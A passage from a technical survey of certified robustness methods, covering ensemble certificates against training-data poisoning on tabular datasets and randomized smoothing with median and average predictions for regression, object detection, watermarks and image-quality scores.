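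Sharing training data without weighting added little on most datasets, as it had for images. Combining the two did much better than either alone on Diamonds, Life and Spambase. A likely reason is that the attacker can no longer target the least robust submodels one at a time. Each change affects a fixed group of submodels, some of which will need a second change.

### Ensembles against nearest neighbours

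For small attacks, the ensembles were more accurate on every dataset. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that peak certified accuracy differed by a factor of at most 3.5, but their detailed results show a larger difference. On Diamonds, the best ensemble certified 77.3% of predictions against one change, almost five times the 15.7% that nearest neighbours certified.

Nearest neighbours could withstand much larger attacks. On Ames they certified 30% of predictions against changes to 4% of the data. On Weather their largest R was five times that of the shared, weighted ensemble, and raising the attack from 1 to 2,400 changes lowered their certified accuracy only from 23.8% to 20.5%.

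That stability is less impressive than it looks, because these models predicted the median of half the training set, which depends little on the particular input. Temperatures in the Weather test data have a standard deviation of 10.3 °C. If they followed a bell curve, always predicting the average would be within 3 °C about 23% of the time. No poisoning attack can move a constant prediction fixed in advance, so a certificate for one in five predictions on Weather means very little. The comparison is more meaningful on Ames, where nearest neighbours were right about half the time. The ensemble was ahead there at R = 20, and nearest neighbours were ahead at R = 40.

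Spambase has the same problem. About 61% of its emails are not spam, so a filter that lets everything through is right 61% of the time and can't be poisoned. Nearest neighbours certified 61.7% at R = 90.

The Spambase results also show that the regression work improved classification. With two classes, the disjoint regression ensemble has the same certificate as DPA, and the shared one closely matches finite aggregation, so the weighted columns can be read as improvements to those classifiers. At q = 151 and R = 25, the shared, weighted ensemble certified 75.7% of emails, against 70.2% without weights and 69.1% for the disjoint ensemble. At R = 50 the figures were 52.8%, 24.9% and 22.8%. Hammoudeh and Lowd called this the state of the art in 2022. The improvement holds for deletions at moderate attack sizes, but 52.8% is again below the accuracy of a filter that lets every email through.

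### How finely to split the data

The largest q gives the largest possible R, but it lowers accuracy a lot on some datasets. On Austin, where each of the 701 submodels was trained on about 17 sales, peak certified accuracy was up to 28 percentage points below the accuracy of a single model trained on all the data. The drop was almost as large on Ames and Life. There was no drop on Diamonds or Weather, although each Diamonds submodel was trained on only about 48 examples.

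Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore advise choosing the smallest q that withstands the largest attack one expects. On Ames, the shared, weighted ensemble certified 70.1% of predictions at R = 8 with q = 25. With q = 251, it certified only 66.0% at R = 1 but still certified 45.3% at R = 40, an attack that the ensemble with q = 25 couldn't withstand for most houses.

They also point out that earlier tests on images understated this drawback. For images, there are pre-trained networks and standard ways of generating extra training examples, which help submodels that have little data. Tabular data usually has neither. Mixup, which creates new examples by blending pairs of existing ones, improved the XGBoost ensembles by several percentage points.

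### How the tolerance affects the comparison

The tolerance for prices was a percentage because prices vary so much. The diamonds ranged from about $340 to $18,800. A fixed tolerance of $500 would have accepted almost any low prediction for the cheapest diamond but allowed an error of less than 3% for the most expensive.

Widening the tolerance raises certified accuracy, but it also favours models that barely use their input. If the tolerance were 10.3 °C instead of 3 °C, the constant temperature forecast would be acceptable about 68% of the time. Certified accuracy is therefore easier to judge alongside the score of a constant prediction at the same tolerance.

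### Certificates for single models

Methods that bound the training process can certify a single trained model without votes, as Sosnin and colleagues did in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2025). *MIBP-Cert* (2024) describes training as an optimisation problem that contains products of unknowns. It certifies more predictions than earlier bounds when the attacker can make large changes to the data. Both papers test different models and attacks from the 2022 work, so we can't tell from their figures whether their methods would beat the ensembles above.

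Hammoudeh and Lowd ended by asking for more efficient ways to prove that a submodel withstands more than one change. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) studies how to certify that a linear fit survives the removal of a given number of examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that removing a very small share of the data, often less than 0.5%, can overturn the conclusions of many influential economics studies, and that brute-force checking quickly becomes impossible. An efficient certificate of this kind could give linear submodels costs well above 2, although it too would cover only deletions.

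## The median prediction under random input noise

The voting methods described so far limit how many votes an attacker can change, which works when the attacker can alter only some training examples or some features. But an attacker who slightly alters every pixel of an image can affect every vote. Randomized smoothing defends against such test-time attacks. Like randomized ablation, it uses one model's outputs on many copies of the input as votes, but it adds random noise to each copy instead of masking features. The attacker can influence all the votes, but only slightly, because noisy copies of the altered input look much like noisy copies of the original.

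### Voting over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible certificate of this kind for classifiers. The method adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each feature. The smoothed model predicts the class that the base model is most likely to give a noisy copy of the input.

With two classes, let p be the share of noisy copies that the base model assigns to the winning class. The smoothed prediction then stays the same under every attack smaller than the certified radius

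σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p is 90% and σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

An attack moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The proof makes no assumptions about the base model, so it looks for the worst one. Among all models that assign a share p of the original cloud to the winning class, which assigns it the smallest share of the shifted cloud? Cohen and colleagues show that the worst model has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. Along the direction of the attack, the cloud is a bell curve, and the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from its centre. An attack of size ε moves the centre ε/σ standard deviations towards the boundary, so the winning class keeps a share of at least

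Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

This is greater than one half if ε is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, the winner keeps at least 68% of the copies under an attack of size 0.2.

A base model with this flat boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone. Because the proof works for any base model, it covers large neural networks, which most other methods for test-time attacks could not handle at the time. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test predictions as correct under every attack of size less than 0.5. The same smoothed model was right 67% of the time without an attack. On their scale, an attack of size 1 could change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

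### A classifier at every threshold

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) extended this certificate to real-valued predictions by taking the median of the outputs instead of a majority vote. For any threshold ξ, whether the base model's output is at or below ξ is a binary outcome, so the classification bound applies. If a share p of the outputs is at or below ξ before an attack, a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) is at or below ξ afterwards. This lower bound is at least half whenever p is at least Φ(ε/σ), and the median then stays at or below ξ. The binarisation is the same as for ensembles, with shares of the noisy copies in place of vote counts.

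The bound holds at every threshold at once, so the user can look for the lowest ξ that passes. This is the value with a share Φ(ε/σ) of the original outputs at or below it. The same argument gives the lower limit. An attack smaller than ε therefore keeps the median between two percentiles of the original outputs,

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44. Under attack, the median then stays between about the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the original outputs. More generally, the p-th percentile stays between the original percentiles Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). At this setting, the 80th percentile stays between about the 27th and the 99th.

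Suppose a model estimates house prices from features scaled so that one unit is 100 square metres of floor area. With a misstatement of size 0.36, a seller could change the floor area by 36 square metres, or by less while also misstating other features. On noisy copies of the house's record, 7.5% of the model's outputs are at or below $243,000, half are at or below $260,000 and 92.5% are at or below $281,000. No misstatement smaller than 0.36 can move the median outside the range from $243,000 to $281,000. If the user instead sets an upper limit of $286,000 and 95% of the outputs are at or below it, the certified radius for that limit is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 0.41.

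The interval is narrow when the outputs are close together. If they are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the median can move by at most sε/σ in either direction. For a linear model, this is exactly the furthest that an attack of size ε can move the prediction, whatever σ is. For other models, the choice of σ matters, because more noise brings the two percentiles closer to the 50th but also spreads out the outputs and can make the prediction less accurate.

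The median needs no limits on the base model's output. Zhang and Frank smooth with the average instead, which requires a different proof.

### Estimating the percentiles

Nobody can compute these percentiles exactly for a neural network, so the user estimates them from n random noisy copies. The 92.5th percentile of the sample may be lower than the true one, so the certificate has to use a somewhat higher output. The q-th smallest output is too low only if at least q of the n outputs fall below the true percentile. With p̄ = Φ(ε/σ), the chance that it is high enough is therefore at least

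Σ C(n, i) p̄^i (1 − p̄)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to q − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n outputs.

Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 copies and required 99.999% confidence in each limit. On average, 1,850 outputs fall below the true 92.5th percentile, but the upper limit must be roughly the 1,900th smallest output to reach this confidence. The lower limit is roughly the 100th smallest. Sampling thus widens the interval to about the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample. An image with 20 boxes of five numbers each has 200 limits, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 0.2%.

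The printed formula sums from i = 1 to q instead, so it can give an output one place too low. With 2,000 copies and this radius, the error is tiny. But the printed formula also allows the largest output as an upper limit no matter how few copies there are. With 100 copies and ε/σ = 2, the largest output falls below the true percentile about 10% of the time.

The number of copies also limits the radius. In the best case for a classifier, the base model gives the same class on all n copies, and the largest radius that can be certified with failure probability α is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The same limit applies to the median, because the largest sampled output is the highest upper bound available. At 99.9% confidence, the largest radius is about 0.55σ with 20 copies, 1.5σ with 100, 2.7σ with 2,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

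The certificate also applies to the exact median over all possible noisy copies, whereas the model in use outputs the median of a sample. With 2,000 copies, the sample median almost always lies between the true 46th and 54th percentiles. To cover the model's output, a user can certify those percentiles instead, which raises the upper limit only from the 92.5th percentile to the 93.8th. Classifiers have a related problem, because Cohen and colleagues' procedure returns no answer when the vote is close, and an attack just inside the certified radius can often cause this.

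### From boxes to numbers

Chiang and colleagues developed median smoothing for object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. They describe each box by five numbers, four for the positions of its sides and one for its label. A detector finds different numbers of boxes in different noisy copies of the picture and lists them in no fixed order, so one has to decide which boxes correspond before taking medians.

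Suppose a picture shows one dog on the left and another on the right. The detector finds the right-hand dog in every noisy copy but misses the left-hand one in 20% of them. If the boxes are sorted from left to right, the first box is the left-hand dog in 80% of the copies and the right-hand dog in the other 20%. The 92.5th percentile for the first box is the position of the right-hand dog, so the certified interval covers most of the picture. The second place in the list is empty in the 20% of copies where the left-hand dog is missed. Neither dog gets a useful certificate, even though the detector finds the right-hand one every time.

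Chiang and colleagues reduced this problem by binning, which means keeping a separate list for each label or for each cell of a 3 × 3 grid over the picture. If the detector misses the left-hand dog, that then doesn't change the list for the right-hand one. They also ran a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, before the detector. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and detector together count as the base model.

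They tested this in 2020 with YOLOv3, a standard detector, on photographs of everyday scenes. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of their combined area. To certify a box, they applied the same test to the worst box within the certified limits. Average precision combines recall, the share of real objects found, with precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct.

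| Sorting | Binning | Denoiser | Average precision | Certified at radius 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector without smoothing | – | – | 48.66% | – |
| By the detector's confidence | None | Yes | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| By position | None | Yes | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| By position | Label | Yes | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| By position | Label and grid cell | Yes | 32.04% | 4.18% |
| By position | Label and grid cell | No | 9.49% | 0.44% |

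Even with the best settings, smoothing cut average precision by about a third on unattacked images, and certified average precision was only about 4.2%. Each image required 2,000 runs of the detector.

### Where the precision went

The four rows with a denoiser use the same detector, noise and percentile bound, and differ only in how they match up the boxes. Better sorting and binning raised average precision by 14 percentage points and more than tripled the certified figure, so a large part of the loss came from matching boxes rather than from the median. The last row shows that the detector's difficulty with noisy images, which it had not been trained on, was at least as important.

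The best version is still about 17 points below the original detector. The experiments don't show how much of this gap comes from imperfect denoising and how much from boxes that still don't line up. Measurement may also account for some of it, because Chiang and colleagues calculated the smoothed detectors' average precision from only five confidence settings, which gives a lower bound.

A second experiment shows the effect of the percentile bound more clearly. It kept the best sorting and binning and varied only the radius. The detector reported only high-confidence boxes, so recall was low from the start.

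| Radius | Limits on the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 89.30% (not certified) | 16.07% (not certified) |
| 0.10 | 34th to 66th percentile | 63.13% | 13.46% |
| 0.25 | 16th to 84th percentile | 41.39% | 10.79% |
| 0.36 | 7.5th to 92.5th percentile | 28.86% | 9.10% |
| 0.50 | 2nd to 98th percentile | 15.82% | 6.78% |

More than half of the correct boxes were still certified at a radius of 0.36. Precision fell much faster because its calculation counts every place in the lists where an attack might add a false box. This problem doesn't arise for a model that predicts a single number, since it outputs no list.

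Certified recall is also lower because Chiang and colleagues certify each side of a box separately. They therefore have to allow for all four sides reaching their worst positions together, even if no single attack could achieve this. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the prediction matches it. An attacker who can move only one side inwards has to move it 50 pixels to reduce the overlap to half, but one who can move all four sides has to move each of them less than 15 pixels.

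When they attacked the smoothed detector, recall fell by only 1.1%. They concluded that the certificate is probably quite loose, which is plausible because it combines many worst cases. But the attack was fairly weak. It took only 20 steps and estimated the best direction from five noisy copies at a time, so a stronger attack might lower recall further.

Two other detectors, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, were more accurate than YOLOv3 without smoothing but slightly less accurate with it. Their certified average precision was only 1.67% and 1.54%, respectively. Accuracy on clean images therefore does not reliably predict how well a detector can be certified.

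### Medians that no copy produced

Chiang and colleagues see an advantage in the median because it is always an output the base model could produce, while an average may not be. This is true when the output is a single number. When the model predicts several numbers and the median of each is taken separately, the base model may be unable to produce that combination, as with the votes of submodels.

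Suppose a detector finds one box, 10 pixels wide and 10 high, in each of three noisy copies of an image. The left sides are at 0, 50 and 100, and the tops are at 50, 100 and 0. The median left side is 50 and the median top is 50, so the smoothed detector draws a box where the detector found nothing in any of the copies. The certificate for each side is still correct, but the certified box may not contain an object.

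If the left side is to the left of the right side in every copy, the same is true of their medians, because raising every value in a list cannot lower its median. But the medians may not preserve other relationships, such as a fixed shape. The median can also be a poor choice for labels, because their codes have no meaningful order. If 40% of the copies give label 1, 20% give label 2 and 40% give label 3, the median is label 2, the least common answer. Chiang and colleagues require the upper and lower limits for the label to agree, which prevents such a label from being certified but not from being predicted.

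### Certifying one number that matters

These problems disappear if the user can reduce the prediction to one number before smoothing. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this for watermarks, hidden strings of bits that identify AI-generated images. Its detector reads 30 bits from an image and reports a watermark if at least 83% of them match the true watermark. An attacker may try to remove a watermark or forge one.

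One watermarking paper compared smoothing each bit by majority vote with taking the median share of matching bits. The median gave better certificates against both removal and forgery. The paper attributes this to the median accounting for correlations between the bits.

Suppose every noisy copy gets 27 of the 30 bits correct, but the three errors fall on different bits each time, so that each bit is correct in 90% of the copies. With σ = 0.1, as in their experiments, the majority vote for each bit has a certified radius of only 0.13. Against an attack of size 0.15, no bit has a certificate, so certifying the bits separately guarantees a share of correct bits of zero. Certifying the median of the share guarantees 90%, because the share is 90% in every copy. Certifying the bits separately also requires a confidence limit for each bit, and to keep the total chance of failure at 0.1%, each of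 the 30 limits may fail only about 0.003% of the time.

The detector's owner knows the true watermark and can therefore compute this certificate in use, unlike most certificates that depend on the true answer.

Image-quality models give each picture a single score for how good it looks. A developer might alter pictures to raise their scores in a public benchmark without improving them. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) applied median smoothing to five such models, with a denoiser trained to preserve the ranking of the images. At a radius of 0.36, the same as in object detection, the certified interval averaged about 4% to 7% of the full range of scores, depending on the dataset. An attack raised the original models' scores by an average of 5.0% of the range. The same altered images raised the smoothed scores by only 0.14%, and the certificates ruled out an average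 rise of more than 2.1%. The attack was designed against the original models, so one designed against the smoothed models might come closer to that limit.

These results are not directly comparable with those for boxes because the noise settings and tasks differ. They suggest that the percentile bound can be useful when outputs don't need to be matched or combined.

A model can have a narrow interval and still predict poorly. On one dataset, median smoothing gave an interval of 5.3% of the range without a denoiser and 6.8% with an ordinary one, but it lowered the rank correlation with human ratings by 0.38 without the denoiser and by 0.14 with it. Scores that barely respond to the picture are easy to certify, as were the nearly constant temperature forecasts. The specially trained denoiser did better on both measures, with an interval of 4.3% and a drop in correlation of 0.09.

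Scoring one image with 2,000 noisy copies took about 300 times as long as usual. Shumitskaya and colleagues state that this many copies would allow ε/σ to reach about 3.3. But at that ratio, the largest of 2,000 outputs would be too low about 37% of the time. Their experiments used ratios of 0.5 and 2, where this problem doesn't arise.

### Noise inside the model

Much of the computing time goes to running the whole model on every noisy copy. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) runs the main part of the network once, adds noise to the extracted features, and runs only a small final part on each noisy version. The prediction is again the median. Scoring an image without a certificate took 33 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for the 2024 method, but with a certificate it took 6.9 seconds, compared with 7.9.

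The method uses a standard certificate for changes to the features, but an attacker changes the image. To convert the certified radius from features to image, the method measures how strongly the features respond to tiny changes in the image and assumes that the response stays the same for larger ones. This is an approximation, so the resulting radius is not strictly proved. For example, if a feature equals the square of an input, its slope at zero is zero, and the formula would certify the prediction against attacks of any size. The method does not certify an image when the measured response is very small, which happened for 1.5% of images, but the response could still grow farther from the image. A strict proof would need a limit on the response throughout the certified region.

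With σ = 0.5, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with human ratings, compared with 0.70 for the 2024 method. This comparison is biased in favor of the new method, because noise of a given size in the features is not equivalent to noise of the same size in the image. When the noise was in the image, combining the outputs by mean, median or trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme outputs first, gave equally accurate predictions. For these models, the choice between them therefore affects the certificate but hardly affects the prediction.

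### Averaging predicted paths

Smoothing can also help without a certificate. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that use a vehicle's recent movements to predict where it will go. In their attacks, a driver deviates slightly from a normal path to mislead the model in another car. To smooth the predictions, the researchers added noise to the recorded movements and took the mean of 20 predictions rather than the median.

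At roundabouts, attacks of up to 1 metre raised the average error of one model, Trajectron++, to 6.3 metres. Smoothing reduced this to 2.7 metres, and adding noise during training as well reduced it to 0.9 metres at the best setting. Without an attack, however, the error rose from 0.12 metres to 0.34 metres with smoothing alone and to 0.50 metres with both. At a left turn, smoothing reduced the same model's error under the largest attack only from 2.06 to 2.02 metres.

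These results are for particular attacks, and Schumann and colleagues leave certified bounds to future work. Even if they switched to medians, twenty copies would certify a radius of at most about 0.55σ at 99.9% confidence, or 14 centimetres when σ is 25 centimetres. That radius would have to cover the changes to all the recorded positions combined.

A path is also a joint output, meaning that its coordinates have to fit together. If the model predicts a left turn for half the noisy copies and a right turn for the other half, the mean path goes straight on. Taking the median of each coordinate at each moment avoids some of these averaged paths, but it can still join parts of different paths into one that no vehicle could follow.

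### What a certified prediction leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet provide security. A classifier's certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class cannot change. It doesn't show that the class is correct or that the input is genuine. If an attacker has already altered the input, the wrong class can be certified. They warn that users who hear "guarantee" may drop other precautions, leaving them with "security theater".

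They make this argument about classifiers, but it applies to regression too. A median certificate for a house with false features can be just as narrow as one for a true record. But if the seller's false record is within 0.36 of the true one, the interval calculated from the false record, $243,000 to $281,000, must contain the median prediction for the true record, because distance is the same in both directions. The user still can't tell whether the record is false, or whether the house is worth close to that much.

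The size and type of attack also matter. Cullen and colleagues point out that certified radii are often too small to rule out changes that people can't see. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing each by one step out of 255 is an attack of size 1.5, about four times the radius used for object detection. Rotating an image slightly can change it by much more. In tabular data, Euclidean distance depends on how the user scales the columns, so a radius means little until someone converts it into the columns' units, such as square metres or years.

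Cullen and colleagues also advise showing certificates only to trusted people, because attackers can use them to guide their search. A regression certificate may reveal more than a classifier's, since its percentiles show how far the prediction might move in each direction.

They argue that overconfidence can cancel the benefit of an improvement that falls short of full security, though they accept that one could see any improvement as worthwhile. For regression, reporting the interval itself may reduce this risk, because a user who sees a range of prices is less likely to mistake it for proof that the prediction is right.

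### Fewer runs for a weaker guarantee

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation needed to certify classifiers by relaxing the guarantee. They first run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. They then choose a confidence threshold that few of the uncertified images exceed when random noise is added, with a correction for attacks. For a new image, they add noise once and approve the prediction if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

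With the usual settings, on average at most 5% of future inputs are both approved and open to an attack that changes their prediction. This bound applies to the whole stream of inputs, not to each one. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the method approved 56% of predictions, while ordinary smoothing certified 70%. Certification took one run instead of 1,950, though finding the predicted class still took another 50. At a radius of 0.5, the shares were 29% and 55%, and at 0.75 the one-run method approved nothing. Using the full certificate whenever the one-run method did not approve a prediction raised the share at 0.14 to 72%, but took 829 runs per image on average.

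The proof should carry over to regression if we replace "the class changes" with "the prediction moves by more than the tolerance". It needs only a reliable certificate for the calibration examples, which median smoothing can provide. But a regressor usually doesn't output a confidence score, so the user would need another quick way to measure which predictions are fragile, such as the spread of a few noisy outputs.

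The saving would probably be smaller too. Fifty runs are often enough to identify the most common class, but the median of 50 outputs falls outside the true 40th to 60th percentiles about one time in six. The guarantee also holds only on average, which may make it unsuitable where each prediction matters. In warfarin dosing, the 5% of predictions allowed to fail could all be for the same kind of patient.

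## The average prediction under random input noise

Median smoothing works for outputs of any size, but sometimes the quantity of interest is an average. For example, researchers judge a game-playing program by its average score, and a classifier's confidence can be measured as the average probability it gives its chosen class over many noisy copies of the input. A certificate for such an average requires bounded outputs, as does one for the mean of an ensemble's votes.

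### Treating the average as a vote

Suppose every output lies between a and b. Rescale the outputs so that a becomes 0 and b becomes 1. The average becomes

p = (average − a)/(b − a).

An output of 0.7 now adds as much to the average as a vote that is "yes" with probability 0.7, so the bound for vote shares also applies to averages. After any attack of size up to ε, the average is at least

a + (b − a)Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

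and at most the same expression with a plus sign before ε/σ. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, prove this bound and use it as a baseline. In the worst case, the model outputs b on one side of a flat boundary and a on the other.

The bound has to allow for regressors that jump between extremes like this, although few do. For example, the house-price model's median stayed between $243,000 and $281,000 when ε/σ was 1.44. If its average output is also $260,000 and it can output any price from zero to $1 million, the bound only guarantees an average between $19,000 and $787,000. If it can output only prices from $200,000 to $320,000, the guarantee narrows to between $209,000 and $311,000, even if the noisy outputs are the same.

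Chiang and colleagues point out that the bound is also weakest in the middle of the range. When ε is 0.5σ, the bound confines an average at the midpoint to an interval covering 38% of the range, but confines an average 95% of the way up the range to an interval covering 11%. An object detector therefore gets weaker certificates for the sides of boxes near the middle of a picture.

If the outputs have no limits, the bound guarantees nothing. Chiang and colleagues give the example of noisy outputs that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The median can move by at most ε/σ, but rescaling gives no bound on the mean because a bell curve has no highest or lowest value.

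### Adding up the thresholds

Kumar and colleagues get a stronger bound by using the whole distribution of the outputs. The average of a bounded output equals its lower limit plus the area under the curve that plots the probability of an output of at least s against the threshold s. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 is 0.2 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The probability is 1 up to 0.2 and one half from there to 0.9, so the area, and therefore the average, is 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55.

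The classification bound applies at each threshold, as it did for the median. Choose thresholds s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n, and let p_j be the probability that an output is at least s_j. After an attack of size up to ε, the average is at least

a + (s₁ − a)Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ε/σ) + Σ (s_j − s_{j−1})Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − ε/σ), summed from j = 2 to n.

This is the area of a staircase that fits under the curve, so using too few thresholds weakens the bound but keeps it valid. A staircase above the curve gives the upper bound in the same way. The lower bound uses only the lower limit a, and the upper bound uses only the upper limit b.

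Adding up the worst cases at each threshold gives the best bound that can be proved from the p_j and σ alone, because one model can be the worst at every threshold at once. That model's output falls in steps along the direction of the attack, and the boundaries between steps are perpendicular to that direction. In other problems, adding up separate worst cases often gives a looser bound than necessary, as it did for the four sides of a box.

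### Two examples

Suppose a classifier gives its chosen class a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy, and the user wants the average to stay above 0.5. The rescaled bound guarantees this only for attacks smaller than Φ⁻¹(0.55)σ, or about 0.126σ, because it must also hold for a model with the same average that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest. With the threshold method, the score reaches every threshold up to 0.55 with probability 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, so the guarantee holds for attacks of any size. Gaussian noise can reach any point, so a model that scores 0.55 on every possible noisy copy gives that score practically everywhere.

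Now suppose the score is 0.9 on half of the copies, 0.6 on 30% and 0.2 on 20%. The average is 0.67. For an attack of size 0.5σ, the rescaled bound is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.67) − 0.5) = Φ(0.44 − 0.5) = 0.476.

For the threshold method, the probabilities of reaching 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The bound is

0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × Φ(0.84 − 0.5) + 0.3 × Φ(0 − 0.5) = 0.2 + 0.253 + 0.093 = 0.546.

The threshold method proves that the average stays above 0.5 for attacks up to 0.68σ, while the rescaled bound proves it only up to 0.44σ.

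### What a sample can prove

In practice, the user has to estimate the probabilities from m noisy copies. Separate confidence limits for thousands of thresholds would each need a tiny chance of failure. Kumar and colleagues instead use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers all thresholds together. With probability at least 1 − α, the share of sampled outputs that reach a threshold is within

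√(ln(2/α)/(2m))

of the true probability, whatever the threshold. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the margin is 0.62 percentage points.

This margin matters most when the outputs agree. If all 100,000 copies score 0.55, the inequality guarantees only that 99.4% of possible copies do, and the rest might score 0. The average then provably stays above 0.5 only for attacks up to about 1.17σ, rather than for attacks of any size. This radius is still ten times the one from the rescaled bound, which sampling lowers to 0.11σ.

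For regression, the same margin makes the upper limit depend on the model's output range again. Suppose the house-price model can output up to $1 million, but predicts no more than $300,000 for any of 100,000 noisy copies. Up to 0.62% of possible copies might still get a higher prediction, and an attack of size 1.44σ could raise that share to 14%. If the model priced all of those at $1 million, the average would rise by about $101,000, so the upper limit must be that much higher.

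A user could reduce this extra allowance by setting a threshold of $300,000 beforehand and using half of the allowed failure probability for a separate limit at that threshold. If no copy exceeds this single threshold, an exact calculation gives a much smaller margin, and the extra allowance falls to under $7,000.

Nothing similar works if the outputs have no upper limit. For the bell curve above, summing over all thresholds shows that the mean, like the median, can move by at most ε/σ, but this requires knowing the exact distribution. A finite sample can't rule out an output so rare that it never appeared and so large that it dominates the average.

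### Certified confidence

Kumar and colleagues developed the threshold method because ordinary smoothing discards a classifier's confidence. A noisy copy of the input that the classifier assigns to a class with a score of 51% counts the same as one it assigns with 99%. If the classifier assigns 95% of the copies to one class, the certified radius is 1.64σ, even if it was barely sure about any of them.

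They found that confidence was only weakly related to certified radius at σ = 0.25 in two image classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Some CIFAR-10 images had high confidence but small radii, and many ImageNet images had low confidence but large radii. Many of these ImageNet images had a radius of about 0.95, the largest that 100,000 noisy copies of an image can certify at this noise level. Confidence may be lower on ImageNet partly because the probability is split among far more classes.

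The 2020 experiments then used 100,000 copies per image and α = 0.001 to certify two measures of confidence, the average score of the predicted class and its average margin. The margin on each copy is the class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The highest-scoring rival may differ from copy to copy, so the average margin can understate the class's lead in average score over any one rival but never overstate it. If the average margin is positive, the class must therefore have the highest average score.

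On both datasets, the threshold method certified noticeably more images than the rescaled bound, for example at a radius of 0.25. When the goal was only to prove that the class stays the same, the margin did slightly better than the average score. Kumar and colleagues checked whether sampling error explained the rescaled bound's poor results. They computed the bound on CIFAR-10 from the raw sample average, with no allowance for error, and it still certified fewer images than the threshold method in most cases.

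Kumar and colleagues note that a certified score of 0.8 means the class is right 80% of the time only if the classifier's scores match its actual accuracy, which the certificate doesn't check.

### Using only the variance

A bound can also use the mean and variance of the scores without the rest of the distribution. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, call this variance-constrained certification. An attack makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely. For each possible copy, take the ratio of its probability after the attack to its probability before. If χ² is the variance of this ratio over the original copies and s is the standard deviation of the scores, the average score can move by at most

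s√χ².

A class with an average score of μ therefore stays above one half, and remains the prediction, if s²χ² is less than (μ − ½)². With Gaussian noise, χ² is at most exp(ε²/σ²) − 1. For the score with three values, s is 0.27, and the three bounds compare as follows.

| Information used | Lowest average after an attack of 0.5σ | Largest attack that keeps the average above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and range | 0.476 | 0.44σ |
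| Mean and variance | 0.527 | 0.58σ |
| Whole distribution | 0.546 | 0.68σ |

Using the variance gives most of the improvement here, but the variance bound worsens quickly for larger attacks. For an attack of size 1.44σ, it would allow the average score to fall below zero, which is impossible, while the rescaled bound still guarantees a score of at least 0.16.

Schuchardt and colleagues needed a bound they could compute quickly because their method uses many noise levels. They study models that make many predictions from one input, such as a topic for every paper in a citation network. For each prediction, they add little noise to the parts of the input that matter most to it and more noise elsewhere. With yes-or-no features, earlier certificates take time that grows exponentially with the number of noise levels, while the variance bound takes time proportional to the number of features.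 A linear program then combines the certificates for all the predictions, since an attacker has to divide one perturbation budget among them.

On the citation network Citeseer, with 500,000 noisy copies, this method achieved average certified radii up to three times as large as those from uniform noise when the attacker could only delete features. Its best accuracy was about seven percentage points higher. Even with uniform noise, the variance bound beat an earlier certificate that used only the predicted classes. When the attacker could add features, however, the variance bound's average radii for another type of network were at least 50% smaller than the earlier certificate's best.

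Suppose the noise deletes 80% of the features that are present and adds 1% of those that are absent, which keeps the data sparse. A feature that the attacker has added then appears in 20% of noisy copies of the attacked input but only 1% of noisy copies of the original. Because of this large ratio, 1 + χ² is 4.65 for one added feature, compared with 1.23 for one deleted feature. These values multiply when the attacker changes several features, so one addition uses up as much of the certificate as seven or eight deletions. Noise that added features more often would help, but Schuchardt and colleagues found that the rate would have to be perhaps 10% or 20%, which would destroy the sparsity.

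### Going back to one threshold

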